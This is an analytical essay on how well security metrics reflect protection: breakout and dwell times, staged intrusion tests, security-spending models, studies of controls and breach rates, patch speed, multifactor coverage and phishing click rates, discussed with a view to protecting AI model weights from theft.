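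CrowdStrike's average breakout time may have changed because the company encountered different attackers. Attackers are unlikely to have become more than four times slower between 2017 and 2019 and then twice as fast within a year. In 2018, CrowdStrike found an average breakout time of about 19 minutes for Russian state groups, four hours for Chinese ones, and nine hours and 42 minutes for criminals. A year with more Russian operations and fewer criminal ones would have a lower average even if every group worked at its usual pace.

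Criminals seem to have become much faster. At 29 minutes, they were 20 times faster than criminals in 2018. This comparison is fairer than one with the 2018 average for all intrusions, which would make attackers look nearly ten times faster. The new definition can hardly explain the change, because starting the clock at initial access should either lengthen the time for any given intrusion or leave it the same.

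Better defence might explain part of the fall in average breakout time. If defenders remove an intruder before he reaches a second machine, he has no breakout time, so the average leaves him out. Suppose three intruders would need 20, 40 and 180 minutes to break out, an average of 80. If defenders learn to remove intruders within an hour, the slowest one drops out of the data and the average falls to 30, though no attacker has become faster.

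Scott Taschler of CrowdStrike, writing for the French security conference Les Assises de la cybersécurité, suggested that a company use breakout time to judge how effective its security programme is. But the average breakout time can fall from one year to the next without the company's own detection getting worse.

The hand-off figures need even more care. The executive edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) puts the median time for one group to hand access to a second at more than eight hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025, and describes this as a collapse in the window for defence. But the second group's "earliest activity" can be the first group automatically installing the second group's malware, with nobody from the second group at a keyboard. In 2022 the first group was more likely to advertise its access on a criminal forum and wait for a buyer. Now it often installs a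 partner's software straight away, so the drop partly reflects a change in how criminals do business.

Defenders may have much longer before the second group starts work. In one 2025 case, an employee visited a compromised website and a malicious program reached his computer. The program installed the second group's software about 70 minutes later, and the group began exploring the network about 45 minutes after that. The defenders had almost two hours to deal with a single infected computer but didn't, and the attackers went on to steal terabytes of data, destroy the backups and deploy ransomware. Such hand-offs also made up only 9 per cent of Mandiant's cases in 2025, up from 4 per cent in 2022.

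### What the figures mean for model weights

A developer trying to protect model weights should compare detection times with the time a thief needs to copy the file. Copying two terabytes at 10 megabytes a second takes a little over two days, so a company that needed Mandiant's median of 14 days to notice an intruder could easily be too late. A thief who expects to go unnoticed for 122 days could copy the same two terabytes at about 0.2 megabytes a second, far below a limit of 10, and such a small flow would be easier to hide among customers' traffic.

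The espionage figure is also the better guide to how long a theft of weights would stay hidden. A state that wants to use stolen weights has no reason to announce the theft, so cases in which extortionists revealed their own intrusions are of little help. Even 122 days may be too low, because it covers only the spies who were caught.

Breakout time is less relevant if an intruder can reach the data from the first account they take over. In August CrowdStrike (2026) described a criminal group that stole data from online services less than five minutes after taking over an account. Model weights would usually take much longer to copy than customer records, but an intruder using an authorised engineer's account could start copying them just as quickly.

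A long dwell time is better evidence of poor detection than a short one is of good detection. If spies remain in a network for more than a year, its owner's detection has clearly failed against them. A short dwell time may mean only that the attacker was noisy, impatient or after a ransom. It is better evidence of good detection when the company found the intruder itself, the intruder was trying to hide, and the company's logs go back far enough to show when the intruder got in.

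### Measuring detection with staged intrusions

Staged intrusions remove several of these problems, because the testers know when each one began and which ones the company missed. Mandiant advises companies to have red teams imitate current attackers and to time how long security staff take to detect and respond. Its suggested methods include misusing a system's own administrative tools, attacking network devices and deceiving employees by phone.

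The score must include the intrusions that nobody noticed. Suppose testers stage 20 intrusions at each of two companies and wait 30 days. Company A notices 12, after a median of two hours. Company B notices 19, after a median of ten hours and always within two days. If the companies calculated dwell time as incident response firms do, from detected intrusions only, A would appear five times better. But if a thief needs a little over two days to copy the weights, B would notice 19 of the intrusions in time and A at most 12. The share of all staged intrusions that a company notices within an hour, a day and a week would therefore be a more useful measure.

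The testers should use the same attack methods each year, so that a change in the result reflects the company's detection and not a different mix of attacks. They can add new methods as attackers adopt them, but should report those results separately. To find out whether a new alarm helps, they could run the same intrusions with it on and off. They should also count false alarms, since a team could detect every intrusion by treating all activity as suspicious.

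Security staff shouldn't know when the test will take place. Mandiant describes a company that suffered two intrusions through the same group of access sellers. The first ended in ransomware. The second began while Mandiant was still helping the company recover, and defenders removed the intruders within two hours of their gaining access. Mandiant attributes the fast response to the staff's heightened vigilance. A company that warns its staff before a test may likewise measure how they perform when they are unusually alert.

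A small number of tests leaves considerable uncertainty, even when every intrusion is detected. A company that detects all 20 staged intrusions could still be missing up to about 14 per cent of such intrusions (at 95 per cent confidence, assuming each had the same independent chance of detection). If it detected all of 100, the limit would fall to about 3 per cent. These limits apply only to the methods the testers used. The group behind BRICKSTORM hid on devices that many companies barely monitor, so a company that stages all its intrusions on office laptops would learn very little about its chances of detecting that group.

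## Whether security spending and controls lower breach rates

A company can stage intrusions to check whether a new alarm detects its testers, but it can't learn from them how many real breaches the alarm will prevent. Economists have worked out how much a company should spend on security if it knows that number. Other researchers have tried to estimate the number from hospital and insurer records and from a national survey.

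### How much to spend in theory

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published the best-known model in 2002. As *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) explains, it starts from three constants: the probability of an attack (p), the probability that an attack succeeds against the present defences (v) and the loss from a breach (ℓ). Without further spending, the company should expect to lose vpℓ. If it spends an extra amount z, the probability that an attack succeeds falls from v to S(z, v), and the company gains

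net benefit = [v − S(z, v)]pℓ − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar lowers the probability of a breach, but by less than the dollar before. They consider two families of functions with this property,

S = v/(az + 1)^b and S = v^(az + 1)

where a and b describe how much protection the money buys.

Suppose a company has a 50 per cent chance of being attacked this year, an attack would succeed one time in five, and a breach would cost $10 million. Its expected loss is $1 million. Suppose also that the first formula applies with b = 1, and that spending $250,000 halves the attacker's chance of success. That spending cuts the expected loss by $500,000. Another $250,000 would reduce the chance of success to a third of its original level, but would cut the expected loss by only a further $167,000. The best amount to spend is $250,000, or 25 per cent of the original expected loss.

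Gordon and Loeb proved that, for both families of formulas, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37 per cent, and can be zero. For the second family, *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) notes that highly vulnerable data become extremely expensive to protect, while data that are already safe gain too little to justify the cost. A manager who always spends most on the weakest system could therefore be wasting money.

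The 37 per cent rule holds only for some shapes of S. *SECAdvisor* (2023), a paper about a planning tool, cites a counterexample and a later proof that the rule holds whenever S is log-convex. This means that each dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk as the dollar before, or a smaller one.

To derive the ceiling, let M be the expected loss that remains after the company spends the best amount, z. The last dollar saves exactly one dollar, so it removes a share 1/M of the remaining loss. Every earlier dollar removed at least as large a share, so the original expected loss, L, was at least M × e^(z/M). The ratio z/L is therefore at most (z/M) × e^(−z/M). Since x × e^(−x) is never larger than 1/e, z/L is at most 1/e.

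Some defences work only once they are complete. If isolating a network costs $900,000 and prevents the whole expected loss of $1 million, but a half-isolated network is no safer than before, the company should spend the $900,000, or 90 per cent of its expected loss. This hypothetical case breaks Gordon and Loeb's assumption of diminishing returns, but it is plausible when an attacker can use whichever route remains open.

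The model also treats the probability of an attack as fixed. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational, self-interested attacker and finds that the defender's optimal spending can then rise to the full potential loss. ℓ is also usually the company's own loss, so it leaves out harm to other people from stolen model weights unless the developer has to pay for it.

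### Why well-protected firms can report more breaches

To use any of these formulas, a company needs to know how quickly spending reduces the probability of a breach. Estimating this by comparing firms that spend a lot with firms that spend little can give the wrong answer. *SoK: Quantifying cyber risk* (Woods and Böhme, 2021) shows how simple statistics can link more security spending, or even installing updates, to more break-ins.

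As with maturity tiers, firms may improve their defences only after an attack, and those with better monitoring notice more intrusions. For example, if a hospital is breached in March and buys an intrusion detector in June, a survey in December will record both the detector and the breach.

Size distorts the comparison too, as it can with maturity tiers and security ratings. These invented figures for 2,000 firms show how it can reverse the result:

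| Firms that had an incident | Many controls | Few controls |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 240 of 800 (30%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Small firms | 10 of 200 (5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| All firms | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |

Among both large firms and small firms, those with many controls had fewer incidents than others within each group. But across all firms, those with many controls had more incidents, because most of them were large and large firms had more incidents. Comparing firms of similar size gives the right answer here, but it wouldn't correct for controls bought after an attack or for intrusions that nobody noticed.

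### Two studies of American hospitals

Kwon and Johnson's *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014) dealt with the timing problem by separating investments hospitals made before a breach (proactive) from those they made afterwards (reactive). Johnson's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* gives the sample as 2,386 US hospitals over five years. The study estimated hazard ratios, which show how the rate of security failures changes with each unit of investment. With investment measured in money, the ratio was 0.960 for proactive investment, a 4 per cent lower failure rate per unit, and 0.998 for reactive investment, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

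Proactive investment seemed to help much less when hospitals were under legal pressure, with a hazard ratio of about 0.99 by the study's figures. Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)* suggests that these hospitals may have aimed to meet the legal requirements instead of analysing their own threats. This is a reason to doubt that forced purchases work, but not to doubt legal duties in general, because the same model links legal pressure itself to fewer failures.

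The comparison may still overstate the benefit of proactive investment. A hospital that has never suffered a breach can't have invested reactively, so the hospitals that did had already proved to be easy or attractive targets. Kwon and Johnson included a statistical correction for this self-selection, but the correction is only as good as its model of why hospitals invest.

In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) used more data and found a less encouraging result. They matched 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013 to more than 5,000 hospitals and counted how many of ten security technologies, such as encryption and fingerprint readers, each hospital used. At the start of the period, each additional technology was associated with about 40 per cent higher odds of a breach.

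Angst and colleagues suspected that some hospitals adopt technology symbolically, to satisfy regulators and other outsiders, while others adopt it substantively and build it into their daily work. They used a model to sort hospitals into two groups, which they labeled symbolic and substantive. In the symbolic group, the link between security technology and breaches grew worse each year. In the substantive group it did not worsen significantly, but more technology wasn't associated with fewer breaches there either. The symbolic hospitals tended to be older, smaller and run for profit.

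However, nobody observed whether staff at these hospitals used the technology. The researchers used a model to infer the groups from how breaches changed over time, then interpreted the group with rapidly rising breaches as symbolic. The model predicts that a symbolic hospital's chance of a breach in 2013 was 38 percentage points higher than a substantive one's, yet only about 2 per cent of all hospitals had a breach that year. If the prediction was right, symbolic adopters made up less than 6 per cent of hospitals.

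Reverse causation is another possible explanation, because the main analysis averages each hospital's technologies over all the available years, so a tool bought after a breach still counts. Angst and colleagues tested for this by comparing one year's technology with later years' breaches, and the other way round, and the results barely changed. They suggest that hospitals that advertise advanced security may attract hackers. When a health system reported a breach, they recorded one at every member hospital. This gave them 515 hospitals with a breach for 2005 to 2010, compared with the 234 that Kwon and Johnson had found.

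Outside hospitals, *Where is IT in Information Security?* followed 260 listed US firms for eight years and also concluded that investing in security measures may not prevent breaches without greater security awareness in the firm.

### A survey that firms had to answer

*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* (Gandal, Moore and colleagues, 2023) uses an official Israeli survey that firms were legally required to complete. The survey covered 20 precautions and attacks in the previous 12 months. The researchers singled out six basic precautions: strong passwords, up-to-date systems, two-factor login, malware detection, encryption and software that its maker still supports. Their sample was the 993 firms that knew of government security guidance issued in 2017.

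Even after adjusting for size and industry, a plain regression linked each extra precaution to a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of an incident, a familiar but counterintuitive result.

The researchers then used an instrumental variable, something that leads firms to take more precautions but has no other connection with incidents. Their instrument was whether a firm said it had fully implemented the guidance. Firms that said they had used 15.8 precautions on average, and 42 per cent had an incident. The others used 14.7, and 49 per cent had an incident. Dividing the 7-percentage-point difference in incidents by the 1.1 extra precautions gives a reduction of about 6 points per precaution. Adjusting for firm size, industry and other features lowered the estimate to 4.7 points.

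Gandal and colleagues estimate that adopting all six basic precautions cuts the chance of an incident from 80 to 42 per cent for the riskiest firms, which were large and used e-commerce and cloud services. This is the most encouraging result in the academic literature, but the estimate is very imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the reported standard error, runs from a reduction of about 81 percentage points to an increase of about 5.

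The estimate also depends on the assumption that the guidance affects incidents only through the listed precautions. Gandal and colleagues regard full implementation as a sign that a firm is vigilant and consider it reasonable that vigilance works only through precautions. But a vigilant firm may also train its staff better or choose its suppliers more carefully. The estimated effect of the six precautions would then include the benefits of these other measures.

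Other errors could make the precautions look less effective than they are. Some firms may have followed the guidance because of an attack, and the researchers expect this to bias their estimate towards zero. An earlier version of the paper (2022) adds that firms that invest little may not know they were attacked.

The survey measured whether a firm "had to handle" any attack, including failed attempts, which is broader than whether it suffered a breach. Only about a tenth of the firms that had handled an attack reported any harm, so a fall from 80 to 42 per cent in such incidents doesn't mean that successful thefts would fall by the same proportion.

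### What insurers' questionnaires add

Insurance claims exclude most failed attempts. In 2023 Marsh McLennan compared clients' answers to its security questionnaire with their later claims. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* lists 12 key controls, including hardening, which means closing off unnecessary ways into a system, such as exposed remote-desktop connections. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, give these results:

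| Control | Claim rate of firms answering "no", divided by that of firms answering "yes" |
|---|---|
| Hardening | 5.58 |
| Restricting administrators' accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring laptops and servers | 2.23 |
| Security training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multifactor login | 1.44 |

According to Computer Weekly's *Prioritise automated hardening over traditional cyber controls, says report*, multifactor authentication had long been one of the three controls insurers most often required, but it ranked last among the controls tested.

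Marsh McLennan examined one control at a time, so the table's figure for hardening also reflects everything else that firms with hardened systems do well. Woods and Seymour show how misleading this can be with an example from another study, in which 69 per cent of ransomware victims with multifactor login paid the ransom, compared with 81 per cent of those without it. Multifactor login doesn't help restore encrypted files, so the firms that had it were probably just better run.

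Inaccurate answers can push the ratios the other way. Suppose that 1 per cent of firms with a control make a claim and 5 per cent of firms without it do. If half of the firms that answer "yes" have installed the control on only a few machines and are no safer than firms without it, 3 per cent of the "yes" group will make a claim. The ratio falls from 5 to about 1.7, although the control works as well as before. A question about multifactor login may be especially prone to this problem, because a firm can truthfully answer "yes" when many of its accounts lack it.

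A more recent Marsh McLennan study, reported by TechIntelPro, tried to measure how well firms manage their controls. Firms with phishing-resistant multifactor login were 9 per cent less likely to have a breach than firms with the standard kind. This difference is much smaller than those in the table, as expected when both groups already use multifactor login.

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies firms that have a defined set of basic controls. The British government promotes the scheme partly by citing fewer insurance claims among organisations with these controls. But firms that seek a certificate may be more careful to begin with, and a simple comparison of claims can't separate the effect of that care from the effect of the controls.

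A 2019 study described by Woods and Seymour also tested the Cyber Essentials controls on paper, using four invented company networks and 200 real software flaws drawn at random. Of these flaws, 137 affected at least one network, and the controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5 per cent of those 137. Woods and Seymour expect real protection to be well below that figure. The study assumed that firms install fixes promptly, and attackers don't choose flaws at random. Only about 5 per cent of known flaws are ever exploited, so a scheme could cover 98.5 per cent of all flaws and still miss some that criminals prefer.

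### Which controls have consistent support

In 2021 Woods and Böhme reviewed the academic studies and concluded that the evidence couldn't show which measures reduce harm. Böhme (2021) wrote in *Quantifying Cyber Risk* that omitted variables and biased samples cast doubt on many results. In 2024 Woods and Seymour added reports from insurers and security firms, for a total of 18 studies, and ranked some controls by looking for those that repeatedly did well.

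The most consistent predictor of incidents was the attack surface, meaning everything an attacker can reach. Firms can reduce it by hardening their systems, for instance by closing open ports. How quickly firms installed fixes was the second most consistent predictor. Monitoring and tighter control of administrators' accounts were also associated with fewer claims, but fewer studies had tested them.

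The choice of technology seemed to matter too. One insurer received claims from 0.19 per cent of customers that ran Microsoft's email software on their own servers, 0.14 per cent of those that used Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07 per cent of those that used Google's. Another insurer found that firms with exposed Fortinet network devices were three times as likely to claim. The products may not have caused these differences, since Google's customers, for example, may be smaller or simpler businesses.

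Much of a business's attack surface comes from its size. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains they managed explained 71 per cent of the variation in abuse, such as phishing sites on their servers. Dozens of security measurements explained only another 3 per cent. A company with a million domains will host more phishing sites than one with a hundred even if it is much better run, so this result doesn't mean security is unimportant. Woods and Böhme found that security helped explain differences in break-ins once researchers accounted for threat and exposure, especially if they used several indicators of security.

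Agreement between the studies doesn't remove the ranking's weaknesses. None of the 18 studies randomly assigned controls to firms, and few were designed to identify causes. Many examined only what outsiders can scan, so they were less able to detect the benefits of controls inside the network. Eleven came from industry and had no conventional peer review. Woods and Seymour find it somewhat reassuring that the best-supported measures are routine maintenance rather than products a security firm could sell.

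They also conclude that governments are unlikely to reduce risk by mandating specific controls, because how well a firm implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has it. Kwon and Johnson's result for hospitals under legal pressure fits this conclusion. But weak evidence that mandates work doesn't show that they fail, and Gandal and colleagues' estimate for the six basic precautions, though imprecise, weighs against the conclusion.

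### What a trial would add

An insurer could settle part of this dispute with a randomised trial. It could choose half of its small customers by lottery, offer them free help hardening their systems, and compare the two halves' claims a year later. The lottery would make the groups similar on average in size, earlier attacks and the care they take. Comparing all the firms offered help with all those not offered it would preserve this balance, even if some firms ignored the offer.

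Such a trial would need many firms because claims are rare. If 2 per cent of customers normally claim and the help halves that rate, the insurer would need about 2,300 firms in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the help cut claims by only a tenth, the insurer would need about 73,000 in each group.

Even a large trial could give a wrong estimate of the effect of helping every firm. Criminals who find the hardened firms too difficult may attack the others instead, which would make the difference between the groups larger than the overall benefit. The difference could also be smaller than the overall benefit, if security at one firm helps protect others. Kwon and Johnson found larger effects for whole states than for single organisations, and took this as a sign that one hospital's security helps others. An insurer could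 look for both effects by offering help to most firms in some regions and few in others.

Governments create natural experiments when they change the rules for some firms and not for others. Britain requires Cyber Essentials certification for certain public contracts, so researchers could compare insurance claims before and after firms first needed the certificate for a contract, using similar firms whose contracts didn't require it as a comparison group. This would largely remove the bias that arises when careful firms volunteer for certification. It would work only if the two groups' claims had followed parallel trends before the requirement and no other security rules took effect at the same time.

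Researchers would also need better records of outcomes. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* criticizes US cyber laws and strategies for rarely giving more than a brief, qualitative description of their goals. A compulsory survey like Israel's, repeated every year with the same firms, could ask when each control was installed and how much of the network it covers. Researchers could then tell whether each control was installed before or after an attack, though the survey would still miss attacks that firms never noticed.

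## Whether patch speed, multifactor coverage and phishing clicks indicate protection

Few companies can wait for a trial or a compulsory survey to learn which controls work. Most rely on numbers their systems already produce: how quickly they install fixes, how many accounts require proof of identity besides a password, and how many employees click on a fake phishing email. These numbers differ greatly in how closely they correlate with real break-ins.

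### Three ways to summarise the same repairs

Patch latency is the time from the release of a fix to its installation. A company can report it as a mean, a median or the share of flaws fixed within a week. In this invented example, three firms each fix ten flaws:

| Firm | Time to fix | Mean | Median | Fixed within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 flaws in 2 days, 6 in 20 days | 12.8 days | 20 days | 40% |
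| B | All 10 in 10 days | 10 days | 10 days | 0% |
| C | 6 flaws in 8 days, 4 in 60 days | 28.8 days | 8 days | 0% |

Each firm ranks first on one measure. An attacker who arrives on day five finds six open flaws at A and ten at each of the others. One who arrives on day 30 finds none at A or B but four at C. A curve of the share of flaws still open on each day would show all of this, while any single figure omits part of it.

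Qualys, which sells software for managing flaws, has produced such a curve for flaws that the US agency CISA lists as known to be exploited, using more than a billion repair records. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that in 2025, 35 per cent of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27 per cent in 2024. The median time from detection to repair stayed at nine days, so a manager who watched only the median would have missed the deterioration.

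The telecoms company Verizon used Qualys's data, among other sources, for its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). The report found that organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. The sample included more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop.

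Verizon's 43 days and Qualys's nine may measure different things. Qualys counts each flaw on each machine, whereas an organisation has fully fixed a flaw only when it has dealt with the last affected machine. If organisations finished only 26 per cent of the repairs, the 43 days is presumably the median for those repairs alone, because the median flaw in the whole set was still open. A company could then make its median worse by fixing some very old flaws. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* calls the same 43 days a mean, which could be very different from the median if a few repairs take months.

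The number of cases fixed early can also rise while their share of all cases falls. According to Abbasi, in 2025 organisations fixed 63.7 million cases before CISA listed the flaw, 30 per cent more than in 2024. But the total number of cases grew by 78 per cent, so the share fixed early fell from 16.6 to 12.1 per cent. Abbasi concludes that manual patching has reached its limit and recommends automated repair, which Qualys wants to sell.

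### Flaws that attackers exploit before the fix

There is fairly good evidence that patch speed is related to ordinary breaches. It was among the most consistent predictors in the insurance and scanning studies, and Verizon found that attackers now get in most often by exploiting a flaw, which accounted for 31 per cent of breaches, compared with 13 per cent for stolen credentials. The 31 per cent figure doesn't measure how many breaches faster patching would have prevented, because some of the flaws had no fix yet.

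Mandiant estimates that the mean time-to-exploit fell to minus seven days in 2025, and says that exploitation "is routinely occurring before a patch is even released". The figure was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A company that installs every patch within an hour of its release would still be exposed for seven days to a flaw with the average 2025 time-to-exploit.

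The mean can be negative even if attackers start exploiting most flaws after the fix. Suppose they start exploiting two flaws 75 days before the fix and eight flaws ten days after it. The mean is (2 × −75 + 8 × 10)/10 = −7 days, yet a company that patches within nine days of the fix would patch eight of the ten flaws before attackers start exploiting them. Mandiant's mean alone can't show whether the real distribution looks like this.

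Time-to-exploit also records only when exploitation begins, and most victims are attacked later. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before a fix was available in July 2025, and that three more did so afterwards. A prompt update would have stopped the last three from using the flaw, but it would have come too late for any company that the first two had already entered.

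### Updating against state-linked groups

Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022), in *Software Updates Strategies*, tested whether faster updates help against more capable attackers. They read more than 500 technical reports and built a database of 352 campaigns by 86 groups between 2008 and 2020. The groups were "advanced persistent threats", the industry's name for skilled, stealthy attackers, many of whom work for states. Of the 162 campaigns known to have used a software flaw, 119 used only flaws that were already public.

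The researchers then took five common programs, including Microsoft Office and Adobe's Flash Player, and worked out which version a company would have had installed each month under different update policies. They counted a campaign as potentially successful if the company ever had a version the campaign could exploit.

| Policy | Updates installed | Campaigns that could succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Every new version, at once | 360 | 22–58% |
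| Every new version, one month late | 357 | 58–64% |
| Only after a flaw becomes public, one month late | 44 | 61–67% |
| Every new version, three months late | 350 | 72–75% |
| Only after a flaw becomes public, three months late | 44 | 74–76% |
| Every new version, seven months late | 337 | 86–88% |
| Only after a flaw becomes public, seven months late | 44 | 85–86% |

The ranges arise because the reports often give only the month of an attack. The lower figure applies if the company updates before any attack in the same month, and the higher one if the attack comes first. For a company that updates at once, the two figures are 22 and 58 per cent, so a few days' delay can matter a great deal. Di Tizio and colleagues put the odds of compromise at 4.9 times as high for a one-month delay as for immediate updates. The probability rises from 22 to 58 per cent, which is about 2.6 times as high.

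Companies that updated only after a flaw became public installed 12 per cent as many updates as companies that installed every version equally late, yet the two groups were about equally exposed. A metric such as "share of available updates installed" would make the first group look negligent and the second nearly perfect.

These percentages probably overestimate real break-ins. Di Tizio and colleagues assumed every campaign continued until 2020 and that an exploit always works on a vulnerable version. The database also contains only campaigns that someone detected and publicly described, which may favour groups that reuse old flaws. It ends in January 2020, when attackers generally took longer to exploit a new flaw than they do now.

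### What multifactor login stops

Multifactor coverage is the share of accounts that require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the user's phone. The largest estimate of its effect comes from Microsoft. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) studied business accounts that showed suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of sessions and confirmed 1,525 compromised accounts with multifactor login and 15,195 without it.

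The reviewers couldn't examine every account, so the researchers used random samples to estimate what share of each group the review represented. The share was between 2.2 and 3.0 per cent for accounts with multifactor login, and between 0.18 and 0.26 per cent for the others. Dividing the confirmed cases by these shares gave about 59,000 compromised accounts with multifactor login and 7.1 million without. The estimated rates of compromise were 0.0079 per cent with multifactor login and 1.0071 per cent without it, so the estimated risk was 99.22 per cent lower with it.

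That number depends heavily on the two shares. If the review had represented the same share of both groups, the confirmed cases would imply a reduction of about 91 per cent. Multifactor login was also not assigned at random, and administrators who require it may be more careful in other ways. All the researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells the login service.

A second test by Meyer and colleagues comes closer to a fair test, because the attackers already had the password. Among 7,861 accounts with multifactor login whose leaked passwords attackers had tried to use, the second step failed 1.44 per cent of the time, so attackers got into about 113 accounts. The failure rate was 1.66 per cent for codes sent by text message and just under 1 per cent for Microsoft's own phone app. The overall rate is excellent for the owner of one account, but an attacker who wants model weights may need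 to get into only one account.

In a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts, cited by Meyer and colleagues, login challenges stopped all automated attacks and 96 per cent of bulk phishing but only 76 per cent of targeted attacks.

An attacker can get past a phone code in several ways. A fake login page can pass the victim's password and code to the real site while the code is still valid. A caller can persuade an employee to approve a login request, or persuade the help desk to register a new phone. Malware can also steal the session token, a piece of data that a website uses to recognize a user who has already logged in.

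Hardware keys defeat fake login pages even if the employee doesn't notice anything wrong. The key signs a message tied to the web address the browser is visiting, so a signature made for the fake site won't work on the real one. But a key doesn't protect a session token from malware, and it adds little if the account still accepts a text message as a fallback.

### The accounts that coverage leaves out

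An AI developer with 5,000 accounts and 98 per cent multifactor coverage has 100 accounts without multifactor authentication. Suppose that 20 of the 5,000 accounts can read the model weights. If those 100 accounts were distributed at random, the chance that at least one of the 20 lacked multifactor authentication would be about one in three (1 − 0.98^20 = 33 per cent).

The gaps in multifactor coverage are unlikely to be random. Automated programs also have accounts, and they can't answer a prompt on a phone. Administrators may also exempt old systems that don't support multifactor login, or keep an emergency account for when the login service fails. Such accounts often have wide permissions, and often nobody would notice an odd login. The developer would learn more from listing every account that can reach the weights, and the weakest login method each accepts, than from raising overall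 coverage from 98 to 99 per cent.

Multifactor coverage also measures only the company's own accounts, although suppliers may have access to its systems. Verizon reports that third parties were involved in 48 per cent of breaches. Only 23 per cent of the third-party organisations it examined had fully fixed missing or badly configured multifactor login on their cloud accounts.

### What a click rate measures

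Companies usually calculate a phishing click rate by sending employees a fake phishing email and measuring the share who click. Many then show a training page to those who click, and treat a falling rate as evidence that the training works. Two large workplace experiments give little support to this practice.

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent each of them eight fake emails. A randomly chosen half saw a training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the untrained half. The researchers suggest that training may have given employees a false sense of security. A short warning above suspicious emails worked much better. Employees who saw one clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 for a group of about the same size that saw no warning.

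Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of the hospital system UC San Diego Health over eight monthly phishing exercises in 2023. Four groups received different kinds of training when they clicked, and a fifth saw only an error page. The trained groups' average failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19 per cent less likely to fail later than those who received one but did not complete it, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

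The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. Only 1.8 per cent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8 per cent clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. If a company sent the holiday email in January and the password email in December, its click rate would fall by 29 percentage points even if employees had learned nothing. A security team judged on its click rate could easily arrange such a drop.

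NIST's Phish Scale is meant to correct for this by rating how hard each phishing email is to recognise. The rater counts the visible clues, such as spelling mistakes or a mismatched sender's address, and judges how well the story fits the recipients' work. An email with few clues and a plausible story is rated very difficult. A company can then limit its comparisons to emails of similar difficulty. A 20 per cent click rate on a very difficult email may be less worrying than 10 per cent on an obvious one.

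The scale is ordinal, so the company can't subtract a fixed number of points for difficulty. Judging how convincing an email's story is also requires knowing the workplace, since an email about a parking fine will be more convincing where staff drive to work. The company could make a firmer comparison by sending the same email in the same month to randomly chosen trained and untrained employees, as Ho and colleagues did.

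The click rate also depends on how long the exercises last. In Lain and colleagues' study, employees clicked on 5.7 per cent of the emails, but 32 per cent of employees clicked at least once. At UC San Diego Health, the share who had clicked at least once rose from 9.7 per cent after the first month to 56 per cent after the eighth. A single exercise therefore understates how often an attacker who keeps trying will succeed.

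A convincing phishing email can get a click even from a small team. If ten engineers receive one and each independently has a 30.8 per cent chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 97.5 per cent. Lowering each engineer's chance by the 1.7 percentage points from Ho and colleagues' trial would reduce this only to about 97 per cent. A click need not lead to a break-in, though. For example, a hardware key might make a stolen password useless.

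Email tests also miss a growing kind of attack. Email phishing started 6 per cent of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, down from 22 per cent in 2022, SecurityWeek reports. Google Cloud (2026) ranks voice-based social engineering, typically a phone call to an employee or help desk, as the second most common way in. In Verizon's wider sample, however, phishing held steady at 16 per cent of breaches. Verizon also found that exercises using phone calls, texts and similar methods had a median success rate 40 per cent higher than those using email, though its chart covers only 35 non-email campaigns.

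Employees' reports of suspicious emails may be a better measure than their clicks. Lain and colleagues found that staff reported new simulated phishing campaigns within minutes of launch and kept reporting throughout the 15-month study. An early report gives defenders time to delete the email from other inboxes and check who clicked. Time to first report measures how quickly an organization detects a campaign, which matters even when somebody is certain to click.

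### Ordinary criminals and patient intruders

Of the three measures, patch latency gives an outsider the best indication of a firm's protection against ordinary crime, especially when it is measured for known exploited flaws on internet-facing machines. Several studies link it to later incidents, and criminals often keep using a flaw long after a fix is released. Multifactor login has a much larger measured effect on a single account, but its coverage is a weaker indicator for a whole firm because an intruder can look for logins that don't require it. Phishing click rates are the least informative, because neither workplace study tested whether they predict real breaches, and the choice of test email can easily affect the rate more than any difference between two firms' staff.

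Slow patching is stronger evidence that a company is exposed to a patient intruder than fast patching is that it's protected. Most of the flaw-based campaigns in Di Tizio and colleagues' database relied on public flaws, so a company that takes months to update is exposed even to groups that don't use a zero-day against it. But fast patching would not have stopped many of the campaigns, because the reports mentioned no software flaw in 190 of the 352. If the results for the five programs held for the other 162, a company that always updated immediately, and before any attack that month, would still have been open to about 64 per cent of all the campaigns. A one-month delay would have raised this to about 81 per cent.

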